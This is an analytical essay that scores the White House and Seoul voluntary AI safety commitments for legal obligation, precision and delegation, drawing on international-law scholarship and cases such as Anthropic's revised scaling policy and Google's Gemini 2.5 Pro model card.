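Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, compares exit clauses in treaties to insurance policies. A state is more willing to accept a demanding agreement if it can leave when the agreement turns out badly. If leaving is too easy, states will do so whenever compliance is inconvenient, and their partners will put less effort into complying. But states may refuse to sign an agreement that is too hard to leave, or may break its rules when compliance becomes more burdensome.

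The White House clause resembles a type of treaty exit that Helfer describes, in which a state's old obligations end automatically when it ratifies a later agreement. Ratification is a definite event, though, and the White House clause has no trigger as clear. The clause also requires only that regulations cover "substantially the same issues", not that they be equally strict, so a weaker law on red-teaming, security and public reporting could end the pledge. Because the clause uses the verb "intend", even the pledge's duration is only a plan.

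The White House text has no exit clause for a company that changes its mind before regulation arrives. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, as Helfer explains, a state may withdraw from a treaty with no exit clause only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The nature of a voluntary pledge surely implies that right, so a White House signatory can leave without giving notice or reasons.

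Seoul signatories have slightly more to do when they leave, because they must give reasons, although they need not give notice. Treaty exit clauses usually work the other way. Helfer reports that they most often require six or twelve months' notice, while the large majority do not require a state to justify leaving. Outsiders can use a company's reasons to dispute its decision, but they may not learn of the decision until it takes effect.

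The Seoul clause is partly a loophole, but it also adds a duty, because without it a company could change course without explaining why. Abbott and colleagues make a similar point about the "supreme interests" clause in arms control treaties. That clause weakens the treaties, but drafters originally added it to limit what might have looked like an unconditional right to leave.

These clauses may help explain why so many of the main duties in both pledges have firm verbs. Helfer quotes the legal scholar Richard Bilder as saying that an agreement that is easy to withdraw from has less need for more specific protections. A company that can revise its whole approach by publishing an explanation has little reason to object to the word "will" in paragraph III.

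### Anthropic's pause commitment

In February 2026 Anthropic removed a commitment to pause from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy predates the Seoul commitments, but it is the kind of document they require, and Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page lists the Seoul text as a related commitment.

The earlier policy tied a model's capabilities to the safeguards it would need. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, if a model required stronger security than the company had in place, Anthropic would monitor any new model during training. If the new model proved at least as capable, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training" until the security was ready. Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so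 posed a serious risk to the world. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some of the stronger safeguards are now only recommendations, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. In an appendix, Anthropic promises delays in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. Version 3.4, from July 2026, still has an appendix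 of commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons on the same day, saying that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone. The policy adds that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

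Critics replied that people had relied on the old promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic had technically reserved the right to change its policy and credits the company for announcing the change openly, but still considers the change a broken promise. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were very clear, and another critic, Oliver Habryka, who recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees said the policy bound the company.

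Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He also concedes that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. The two sides agree on much of what the old text allowed, but disagree over how much a company owes to people who believed the firm sentence and gave less weight to the footnote.

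On the four-point wording scale, the old promise to pause scores 2 because Anthropic judged whether the exception applied. The new promises to delay also score 2, since Anthropic judges whether it has a lead and whether its competitors are safe. The industry recommendations, which it will "strive to advance", score 1. Because the old and new promises get the same score, the scale doesn't show the most important change, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could relax them if competitors had weaker ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

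### Whether the Seoul wording permitted the change

Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments ties further development to a company's own thresholds and makes no exception for what competitors do. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is hard to reconcile with that. In the regular Risk Reports it now publishes, Anthropic will explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and it may compare those risks with the ones competitors already impose. The thresholds in paragraph II are meant to identify intolerable risks, but a company has not really declared a risk intolerable if it can accept that risk because others are taking it too.

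How firmly the Seoul commitments bind a company depends on the revision clause, which has two plausible readings. The clause allows organisations' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to meeting the three outcomes to evolve. Read literally, this covers everything in the eight paragraphs, including the promise not to develop or deploy, and only the outcomes are fixed. On a narrower reading, companies may change how they keep the promises but not the promises themselves. The argument for the narrower reading is that, under the literal one, a commitment "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" would last only until the company published a reason to abandon it.

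The literal reading is probably the better one, because the words in brackets are difficult to explain otherwise and they cover paragraph IV. The sentence doesn't limit the reasons a company may give for a change. A strict reader could object that the clause begins with "the evolving state of the science", while much of Anthropic's reasoning was about politics and competition, but that phrase explains why the drafters allowed revision. Anthropic changed its approach and published its reasons, so the Seoul wording probably permitted what it did.

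Even on the narrower reading, rewriting a policy breaks only the duty to set out processes. Anthropic would break the promise not to develop or deploy only if it went ahead with a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. Its announcement of version 3.0 does not mention the Seoul commitments or claim to be released from them. Anthropic's version history records that version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

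An earlier change shows how little the duty to give reasons may require. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned a 2023 promise about ASL-4, the level of safeguards above the one it was then introducing. Anthropic did not highlight the change in its version history, though it did discuss it in a marked-up copy linked from that page. In its March 2025 changelog, Anthropic wrote that it dropped a commitment to define tests for each level in advance because the thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels. Since the Seoul clause calls only for "public updates", a sentence in a changelog would arguably be enough.

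### What domestic law adds

A non-binding promise can still have legal consequences if it misleads someone. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in American commerce, and the Commission has used it against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies. The Commission could use it against a company that broke a safety pledge, but the case would be harder to make. The pledge would have to matter to customers' decisions, and many customers have never heard of these pledges. A company would also be in a stronger position if it had openly announced a change to its pledge. The clearest target would be a false statement about present practice, such as a claim to have tested a model when no test took place.

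US securities law likewise prohibits materially misleading statements to investors, which matters for listed signatories such as Microsoft and Amazon. Courts often dismiss claims based on general or aspirational language because no reasonable investor would rely on it. The phrase "commit generally to" would therefore be a poor basis for a lawsuit, while a specific statement that the company limits access to its model weights would be a better one. The choice of verb thus matters even when a pledge creates no duty as a promise, because the company can still be liable for it as a statement of fact.

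State law comes closer to enforcing the Seoul model. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, a requirement similar to the Seoul clause on giving public reasons. The law also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic has cited New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act as similar requirements to create and publish frameworks.

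These laws do not necessarily apply to the document that contains a company's boldest promises. Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the requirements of SB 53 and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If that division holds, a company could keep its statutory framework modest and put its bolder promises in a document it can drop. This would not protect the company completely, because the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is not limited to the statutory framework.

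The legal status of both pledges therefore stays low. A Seoul signatory that never published a safety framework would break its pledge. If it were also a large frontier developer under California law, it would probably break SB 53 too, but California could fine it only for breaking the statute.

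## Precision: what the words leave open

A pledge can use a firm verb and still leave open what a company has promised to do. White House commitment 6 scores 3 for wording because companies "commit to publish reports" on new models, but it gives no date for the reports. In 2025, Google and its critics disagreed over whether a three-week wait for a report had broken the promise.

### Rules, standards and who interprets them

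Abbott and colleagues give five indicators of precision, from high to low:

1. determinate rules, which raise only narrow issues of interpretation;
2. substantial but limited issues of interpretation;
3. broad areas of discretion;
4. standards, which have a clear meaning only in a specific situation;
5. provisions under which nobody can determine whether conduct complies.

Treaties often leave governments broad discretion. A labour agreement attached to the North American Free Trade Agreement requires governments to "provide for high labor standards", without defining "high". Abbott and colleagues argue that governments usually choose such phrases deliberately, because tighter wording is not politically feasible.

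When a legislature sets a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, which is a rule, it decides in advance what is forbidden. If it bans reckless driving instead, which is a standard, a court usually decides what counts as reckless after someone has driven. The court can allow for fog or an empty road, but drivers know less beforehand about what it will forbid.

Drafters often combine precise rules with general ones. The competition rules in the Treaty of Rome banned price-fixing agreements. They also banned agreements that distort competition, to cover schemes the drafters could not foresee, and authorized the European Court to apply this general ban. Its vagueness gave the court power. Governments understand this effect and sometimes resist it. At the 1998 conference that approved the charter of the International Criminal Court, the United States wanted to limit the court's authority, so it pressed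 for "clear, precise, and specific definitions" of each offence.

Without a court to interpret a promise, vague wording lets whoever made it decide what it means. In White House commitment 3, a company promises to keep its model weights in an "appropriately secure environment", and the company itself decides what is appropriate. The pledge also has no legislature behind it that could overturn a self-serving reading.

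Precise wording does not always make a promise stricter. A vague rule can restrain people more, as with the drivers who slow down more for a "drive slowly" sign than for a limit of 55. Abbott and colleagues add in the same footnote that precise drafting can create exceptions and loopholes. White House commitment 5, on marking AI-generated content, is clearer but narrower because it excludes the default voices of AI assistants and audiovisual content that people can readily distinguish from reality.

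### Five questions for each provision

Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. A coder can find the gaps by asking five narrower questions: which models the provision covers, what act it requires, how much is enough, when it must be done, and what evidence would show that it was done. The table lists the answers for White House commitment 6, on public reports, and paragraph II of the Seoul text, on thresholds.

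| Question | White House 6 | Seoul II |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | New "significant" public releases that fall within the scope rule | General-purpose models that match or exceed "the most advanced models" |
| What act? | Publish a report | Set out thresholds and assess whether models have breached them |
| How much is enough? | Four kinds of content that a report "should" include, with no minimum depth | The company chooses the risks and the level |
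| By when? | No date | No date in the paragraph, though the framework that contains the thresholds had one |
| What evidence? | The published report | The published thresholds; for the assessments, the company's own records |

Commitment 6 is clearest about the act of publishing a report, because anyone can see whether one exists. The report should cover safety evaluations, limitations that affect how people should use the model, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. A paragraph on each might be enough, since the commitment sets no level of detail.

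The word "significant" makes little difference to which models need a report, because the original scope rule covers only models more powerful than the industry frontier, and any such model is surely significant. The wording leaves open two larger questions, whether a model is "overall more powerful" than its rivals and when its report is due. Commitment 6 scores 2 for precision because a coder can point to both gaps and a company's full records would settle everything else.

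Paragraph II is harder to score. The act is fairly clear, but the company decides how much is enough, which is the question most readers care about.

### The undefined terms

Both pledges rely on adjectives and adverbs that they never define. The main ones are:

| Term | Where | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Major public releases" | White House 1 | Whether an update, a preview or a test version counts |
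| "Significant" | White House 1 and 6 | How much attention a listed risk needs in red-teaming; which releases and limitations belong in reports |
| "Robust" | White House 3 and 5 | How much insider theft a detection programme must catch; how hard a watermark must be to remove |
| "Appropriately secure environment" | White House 3 | Which attackers it must keep out |
| "Severe risks" | Seoul II | Which kinds of harm count, and on what scale |
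| "Intolerable" | Seoul II | Who has to find the risk intolerable |
| "Adequately mitigated" | Seoul II | How much risk may remain |
| "Trusted actors" | Seoul II and VII | Who has to trust them, apart from home governments, which the text names |

Governments said more about severe risks in a separate statement at Seoul. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* describes how ministers from 27 countries and the European Union gave examples, such as helping malicious actors acquire chemical or biological weapons. The ministers also hoped to develop shared thresholds before the French summit. Under paragraph II, company thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements", but the ministers' statement of ambition gives companies little to align with. China did not join the statement, although Zhipu.ai, a Chinese company, signed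 the company commitments.

"Severe", "robust" and "adequately" are vague. Reasonable people can agree on the clear cases and still disagree about the borderline ones. A numerical threshold or a few worked examples would leave fewer borderline cases.

An ambiguous term has two or more meanings, and examples help only if they show which one the drafters intended. In the phrase "all new significant model public releases", "significant" could describe the model or the release. If a company makes a small change to a famous model and gives it to every user, the release is significant, but the new model may not be. "Trusted actors" is ambiguous as well as vague, because the company and the public may trust different people.

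General wording is often harmless, because a promise can offer a broad choice of recognizable actions and still be easy to check. White House commitment 4, for example, lets a company choose among several ways to reward people who report weaknesses, and a coder can easily tell whether the company has any of them. Abbott and colleagues tend to group general wording with vague wording, and a very general promise, such as one to protect children, is indeed impossible to check.

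Other terms, such as "frontier", "current best practices" and "the most advanced models", may be fairly clear on a given day but cover different things a year later. The Seoul text defines "frontier AI", but the definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, so it has to be applied again whenever a better model appears. Drafters can fix what a term covers by naming a date or a list of models, but the text then goes out of date.

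### The scope rule that changed in September 2023

Which models most of the White House text covers also depends on a term whose meaning shifts over time. Commitments 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 apply only to models or systems "within scope". For the first seven companies, in July 2023, this meant models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this excluded every system no more capable than GPT-4.

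When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) replaced the industry frontier with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". To see the effect, suppose that everyone agreed on a single score for how powerful a model is:

| Case | Company's own best | Best that anyone has released | New model | July rule | September rule |
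|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lagging company improves | 50 | 80 | 60 | Not covered | Covered |
| A lagging company takes the lead | 50 | 80 | 85 | Covered | Covered |
| The leader releases a cheaper model | 80 | 80 | 70 | Not covered | Not covered |
| A company releases a record-breaking model but keeps a stronger one in-house | 90 | 80 | 85 | Covered | Not covered |

Under the July rule, the lagging company could release its new model to millions of people without red-teaming it or publishing a report. The September rule covers such a release. Without it, the pledge might have required very little of newcomers such as Adobe and Salesforce, which might never have built a model more powerful than GPT-4's successors.

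The last row shows a gap that the September rule creates. The July examples compare a new model with "currently released" ones, while the September rule compares it with anything the company has "produced". A company could therefore release the most powerful model on the market and not have to report on it, if it had already built a more powerful one and kept it private. The drafters probably did not intend this, but their wording allows it.

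Both rules also depend on the word "current", which is ambiguous. If it means current when the companies signed, the rules cover more models every year, because almost any new model from a leading company now beats GPT-4. If it means current when the new model appears, the rules cover only models that set a new record for the industry or the company. The July text names specific models, which favours the first meaning, but the word "frontier" suggests a threshold that moves, which favours the second.

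Whether OpenAI needed to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 depends on how "current" is read. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that OpenAI declined to publish one because the model was "not a frontier model". That reason is fair if the "current" frontier moves as new models come out, since OpenAI's reasoning models, including o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. If the frontier is fixed at the date of the pledge, GPT-4.1 probably needed a report, because OpenAI promoted it as more capable than GPT-4o, which came out after GPT-4.

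"Overall" is also imprecise, because there is no agreed single score like the one in the table. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) compares the model with its rivals on ten tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro led on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, with 18.8% against 14.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini. On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, it scored 63.8%, behind Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 70.3%. Whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was more powerful overall depends on how much weight each test gets.

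The September text adds other qualifiers. In red-teaming, companies have to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The sentence on what an information-sharing forum can do now requires sharing to be consistent with "contractual obligations", which a company partly writes for itself. Neither text makes clear whether the first seven companies moved to the new scope rule or kept the old one. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by grading each company on its flagship model, which they thought suited both versions.

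### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Paragraph II of the Seoul text requires each company to write its own danger limits, and two careful coders could easily score it differently.

A coder could give paragraph II a 1, for broad discretion. It doesn't specify how dangerous a model may become before a signatory has to act, and it contains no list of harms or unit of measurement. One company could treat a small chance of a hundred deaths as intolerable and another could set the threshold at a million, and both would have set out thresholds.

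The argument for a score of 2 is that the paragraph requires companies to produce a document and specifies fairly clearly what it must contain. A law could similarly require drivers to choose their own speed limits and paint them on their cars. It would not make anyone drive slowly, but a police officer could easily check whether a car had a number on it. The precision score leaves out stringency, which in this example is how low the limits are. The Seoul text also rules out empty thresholds by adding that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". A promise only to avoid unsafe releases would not meet that condition.

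The test with complete internal records favours a score of 2, because the records would show whether a company had set thresholds. A company that published a long framework of principles with no thresholds would be in breach, even if it had done a great deal of work. The score is not 3 because the text does not define "severe" or specify who should be able to assess a breach. An outsider with the published framework could not assess much without the company's test results.

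This arrangement leaves precision to the companies, whose own documents also use vague words. The May 2025 update of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) defines one of Google's thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels", as the point at which a model could "significantly assist" someone with few resources and so bring a "substantial increase" in that person's ability to cause mass casualties. Google decided that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached this level because the model did not yet "consistently or completely" enable progress through the key bottlenecks, which is arguably a higher bar than significant assistance. Google wrote the threshold, ran the tests it reported and interpreted the result, so no outsider could insist on the lower bar.

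The same document also shows this approach working. Google sets internal alert levels well below the thresholds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached one of these for cyberattacks. Google disclosed this, promised more frequent testing and said it would speed up its work on safeguards. An alert level is a reasonable way to monitor "how close" a model is to a breach, as companies are asked to do in Paragraph II.

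The Seoul text also uses "threshold" in two senses. In paragraph II, a threshold is a level at which a risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", so a model can exceed it and still be acceptable with good safeguards. In paragraph IV, companies continue only if the "residual risks", those left after safeguards, stay below the thresholds. The closing definitions allow both senses, since companies may define thresholds by what a model can do or by the safeguards in place.

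Google's levels measure capability, because they describe what a model could do without appropriate mitigations. A filter that blocks questions about weapons lowers the risk but leaves the model just as capable. If thresholds measure capability, the promise in paragraph IV to keep "risks below the thresholds" compares risk with capability. Most readers would take it to mean that the safeguards must be good enough, which again depends on the undefined word "adequately". The promise not to develop or deploy is therefore more precise for some companies than for others, even though every signatory agreed to the same sentence.

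### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of "release"

Commitment 6 requires reports on "public releases", and Seoul paragraph I has companies assess risks before "deploying" a model. Neither pledge defines either term, and Google's conduct in the spring of 2025 tested the limits of both.

On 25 March 2025, Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental as "our most advanced model for complex tasks" (Kavukcuoglu, 2025, *Gemini 2.5*). Developers using Google AI Studio and Gemini Advanced subscribers could use it that day. TIME reported that within days Google had offered it to all its hundreds of millions of free users. Google had not published a model card, the document in which it usually reports safety tests.

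In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) connected the missing card to commitment 6 and to Seoul paragraphs VII and VIII. Google told them that it had tested the model internally before release and that a report was "forthcoming". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the card was delayed because the model was an "experimental" release, meant to gather feedback in a limited way, and that the card would come with the production launch. TIME later recounted her explanation.

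Google published the first card on 16 April, 22 days after it released the model. The card mentioned no testers from outside Google. On 28 April, according to TIME, Google replaced it with a 17-page version that gave detailed results on dangerous capabilities and mentioned external testers without naming them. A longer technical report followed in late June.

On 29 August the activist group PauseAI published an open letter from British parliamentarians to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Press reports counted 60 signatories, while the page for *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63. The signatories accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, particularly paragraph VIII, and argued that a model anyone on the internet can use has been deployed, whatever its label. They asked Google to adopt that definition of "deployment", publish a timeline for future safety reports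 and name the outside testers of each model.

In April, Google had already called the charge that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". In reply to the letter, it said that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other third parties had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5 (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google also told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after 25 March.

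Whether that testing came before deployment depends on how deployment is defined. If Google deployed the model on 25 March, the institute's results came too late to inform the decision to deploy. If deployment means general availability, the institute may have had weeks to test first. Even if the model was deployed on 25 March, Google did not clearly break paragraph I, because companies "should" consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and Google says it did its internal tests in time.

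Google's own documents support its critics on the meaning of "release", because they use the word for two events months apart. Kavukcuoglu's announcement called the experimental version "our first 2.5 release". In the April card, Google described red-teaming "prior to release" but also promised a technical report once per model family's "release", after general availability.

The labels also did not follow changes in the model. The April card was for Gemini 2.5 Pro "Preview", but every Gemini 2.5 Pro benchmark score in it came from the experimental model of 25 March. In the May update, Google explained that it now used "Experimental" for the model it had previously called "Preview". A company can delay a real release if it wants to. Google's *Gemini 2.5* update later that spring announced that Deep Think, a more powerful mode, would go to a group of trusted testers before the wider public,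 to leave more time for safety evaluations. An offer to all free users does not limit access in this way.

Google has a better defence on timing. Commitment 6 requires a report "for" each release but sets no deadline, so a report published three weeks after a release is still a report for that release. The critics can answer that the commitment begins by acknowledging that users "should understand" the limits of the systems they use, which is hard to do before the report is out. That is a good argument about the commitment's purpose, but a court would have to weigh it against the lack of a deadline, and no court is considering the case.

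The critics' strongest point under commitment 6 may be the first card's omissions. Under that commitment, reports "should" include the results of adversarial testing and a discussion of societal risks such as fairness and bias. The April card listed human red-teaming among Google's methods but gave results only for automated evaluations, and it did not discuss fairness or bias. These omissions are easy to see because this part of the commitment is fairly precise, but it is weak because "should" makes the list a recommendation.

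Paragraph VIII looks less clear than the campaigners claimed. In its background document *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI accused Google of violating the "spirit" of paragraph I but of "explicitly" violating VIII, by not stating whether governments had taken part in testing even when reporters asked. Paragraph VIII requires companies to explain how outsiders are involved in assessing "their AI models and systems". It doesn't require them to do so for each model, name the testers or answer journalists, and it sets no deadline. Google's silence until August went against the paragraph's purpose, but whether it was a breach depends on how long a company may take to give its explanation.

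The parliamentarians could not ask a tribunal to rule on what "deployment" means, so they asked Google, the company whose conduct was in dispute. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires a frontier developer to publish its transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model (DLA Piper, 2025). A report published 22 days after deployment would therefore be late, and a court could reject a developer's argument that an experimental launch was not deployment.

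## Delegation: whether anyone outside the company has authority

Google's critics had no tribunal to hear their complaint, but a pledge can give outsiders some power without creating a tribunal. It could appoint an auditor, provide a mediator, or let a government institute publish its test results. The delegation score measures how much power a text gives outsiders.

### From a forum to a court

Abbott and colleagues rank delegation on two lists, one for settling disputes and one for making and applying rules. The table gives both lists in full, from high to low, with each level's score on the four-point scale.

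| Score | Settling disputes | Making and applying rules |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Courts with general jurisdiction that private parties can use; courts with limited jurisdiction, access or authority; binding arbitration | Binding regulations with central enforcement; binding regulations that need consent or allow opting out; binding internal policies, and approval of sanctions that members impose themselves |
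| 2 | Non-binding arbitration | Coordination standards; draft conventions, and monitoring with publicity; recommendations, and confidential monitoring |
| 1 | Conciliation and mediation; institutionalized bargaining | Normative statements; a forum for negotiations |
| 0 | Pure political bargaining | No equivalent level |

In pure bargaining, either side can reject a proposal without giving a legal reason. The parliamentarians' letter to Google and Google's reply were bargaining of this kind. A mediator, which the World Trade Organization offers its members, can help the parties agree but cannot impose a result, whereas courts and binding arbitrators can.

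It also matters who can start a case. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states, while some human rights bodies accept complaints from individuals. A body attached to an AI pledge might investigate only at a government's request, or it might also take complaints from employees and campaign groups.

The list for making and applying rules starts at the lowest level of delegation, a forum where the parties can talk. At higher levels, the International Labour Organization drafts conventions for governments to adopt, and the International Civil Aviation Organization issues technical rules, often as recommendations. The World Bank writes policies on matters such as environmental assessment, and these become binding when included in a loan agreement. Its Inspection Panel supervises compliance, often after a private complaint.

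Monitoring comes in the middle of this list. A monitor may have no power to punish anyone, but Abbott and colleagues argue that publicity is an implicit sanction on states that want to be trusted. AI companies also want to be trusted, so a monitor free to publish its findings could matter a good deal even under a voluntary pledge.

### Naming an outsider is not delegation

In *The Concept of International Delegation*, Bradley and Kelley (2008) define international delegation as two or more states granting an international body the authority to decide or act. The idea of a grant applies just as well to companies.

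Delegation requires a grant of authority to an outside body, which a commitment alone does not provide. The first 71 articles of the UN convention on migrant workers set out what states promise to do, and the articles after them set up a committee whose authority states can accept to different degrees. A campaign group acting on its own initiative may watch governments as closely as an official monitor does, but this isn't delegation because no government has granted the group authority.

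Bradley and Kelley count an outsider's authority to give advisory opinions as delegation, even if its decisions aren't binding. They contrast this with a narrower definition by the legal scholar Edward Swaine, under which states delegate only if they let a body develop binding rules. Swaine's definition would be of little use here, because every provision in both AI pledges would fall far short of it.

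"The Concept of International Delegation" lists eight types of authority that states can grant to an international body: making laws, settling disputes, regulating, monitoring and enforcing, setting agendas, doing research and giving advice, carrying out policy, and passing its authority on to someone else. Most of the outsiders in the AI pledges have roles that come close only to research and advice.

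Delegation is a grant of authority, so for each outsider that a provision names, the coder asks whether the text lets that outsider interpret the promise, monitor the company, publish findings or decide anything without getting the company's permission each time. The company's initial agreement to the text does not rule out delegation, because all delegation starts with consent.

A provision scores 3 if an outsider can act without further permission and its decisions bind the company, and 2 if the outsider can act without permission but its decisions aren't binding. If the outsider needs permission, the provision scores 1 if it commits the company to a forum or to regular consultation, and 0 if it only mentions an outsider.

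Delegation needs its own score partly because, as Bradley and Kelley point out, precision indicates a high level of legalization but may indicate a low level of delegation. If a pledge appointed an auditor to check whether a company encrypts its model weights, the auditor would have little to decide. It would have much more power if it had to check whether the weights are in an "appropriately secure environment", because it could decide what that phrase means.

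### The outsiders in the two texts

The pledges mention outsiders often. The table covers those with a possible role in carrying out or checking the promises.

| Outsider | Where | Role in the text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent domain experts | White House 1 | Companies draw on them for red-teaming | 0 |
| A "forum or mechanism" | White House 2 | Companies can develop and adopt shared standards through it | 1 |
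| Governments, civil society and academia | White House 2 | Companies engage with them "as appropriate" | 0 |
| People who report flaws | White House 4 | They can earn a reward | 0 |
| Industry peers and standards bodies | White House 5 | Companies work with them "as appropriate" on a technical framework | 0 |
| Third-party evaluators, home governments and other bodies | Seoul I | Companies "should" consider their results "as appropriate" | 0 |
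| "Trusted actors", including home governments | Seoul II | They "should" have input into thresholds | 0 |
| "Trusted actors", including home governments or an "appointed body" | Seoul VII | Companies "should" share some non-public information with them "as appropriate" | 0 |
| Governments, civil society, academics and the public | Seoul VIII | Companies explain how they are involved, "if at all" | 0 |

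The domain experts in White House commitment 1 are a borderline case. A company that relied entirely on its own staff would break the commitment, so the experts have a guaranteed role. But the company chooses them, sets their task and decides who sees their findings. Another coder might call this consultation and give it a 1, but then any promise to hire a consultant would count as delegation.

Only the forum in commitment 2 scores above 0. It gets a 1 because Abbott and colleagues include forums on their list, and because a company that refused to join or set one up would break its promise. The 1 is weak because the forum's members may all be AI companies, and nothing in the text obliges a company to follow a standard that the others support. Bradley and Kelley think the annual G7 and G8 summits involve "at most a minimal delegation", since the leaders have not granted the group any authority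 in advance. The companies have not granted the forum any authority in advance either.

Commitment 2 also cites the AI Risk Management Framework, written by the US standards agency NIST, as an example of a shared standard. But the companies promised only a forum through which they "can" adopt standards "such as" this one. If they had promised to follow the framework, NIST would have had real authority, because it could have changed their duties by revising it.

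Commitment 4 offers researchers a reward for reporting dangerous flaws in a model, but it grants them no new authority. A researcher may be able to publish a flaw without asking the company, but that ability doesn't come from the pledge. The company also writes the rules for claiming the reward. Since "responsible disclosure" usually means giving a company time to fix a flaw before announcing it, a researcher who wants the reward may have less freedom to publish than one who doesn't.

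In the Seoul text, home governments have the best claim to authority of any outsiders. The text, as AGORA reproduces it, defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. Under paragraph I, companies should consider evaluations by these governments and by "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". A home government can therefore choose additional evaluators, but the company still decides whether considering their results is "appropriate".

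Paragraph II comes closer to giving governments the power to make rules. Under it, company thresholds "should" align with relevant international agreements that bind the companies' home governments. If governments agreed on a limit for, say, help with biological weapons, they would in effect set part of each company's threshold. The score stays at 0 because the sentence uses "should" and falls outside the main duty, but a later pledge could turn this into delegation by changing that one word.

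Paragraph VII gives the "appointed body" no right to demand information. It also does not specify who appoints the body, though the natural reading is the home government.

Paragraph VIII is the only part of either pledge that mentions outsiders assessing whether a company follows its own safety framework. It scores 3 for wording strength but 0 for delegation, because a company can comply by saying that no outsider is involved.

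### How to score an absence

Neither pledge names anyone to hear complaints, verify what companies do or rule on whether a company has broken its promise. Governments announced both pledges, but neither text gives them the power to do any of this.

A provision that mentions no outsider, such as White House commitment 3 on model weights, scores 0 for delegation. Blanks are for missing data, as when a coder has lost a page of a treaty or cannot read an annex. Both pledges are short and complete, so the coder knows that they name no outside body with authority.

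The choice affects the results. One of the eight White House provisions has some delegation. If a coder left blanks for the four provisions that name no outsider with a possible role, the share would rise from one in eight to one in four, and the pledge would look twice as open to outsiders because it left them out of four provisions.

An absence of delegation is informative because treaties often delegate. In *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, Koremenos (2008) used a large data set from the United Nations Treaty Series and found that almost half of all international agreements delegate something, most commonly dispute settlement. Delegation to outside bodies is more common when an agreement has more parties, when the parties differ more, and when enforcement or uncertainty is a problem. The AI pledges have all of these features. The comparison is loose, since the agreements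 she studied are mostly binding treaties between governments, but it suggests that drafters facing similar problems often choose to involve a third party.

It is less clear whether to record the absence of an outside body for each provision or for each document as a whole. A complaints body usually covers a whole agreement, as the migrant workers committee does. Recording its absence for all sixteen provisions would make two facts, one about each document, look like sixteen. But some outside bodies have a narrow remit. If the Seoul signatories had appointed an auditor only for their security controls, paragraph III would deserve a higher score than the other paragraphs.

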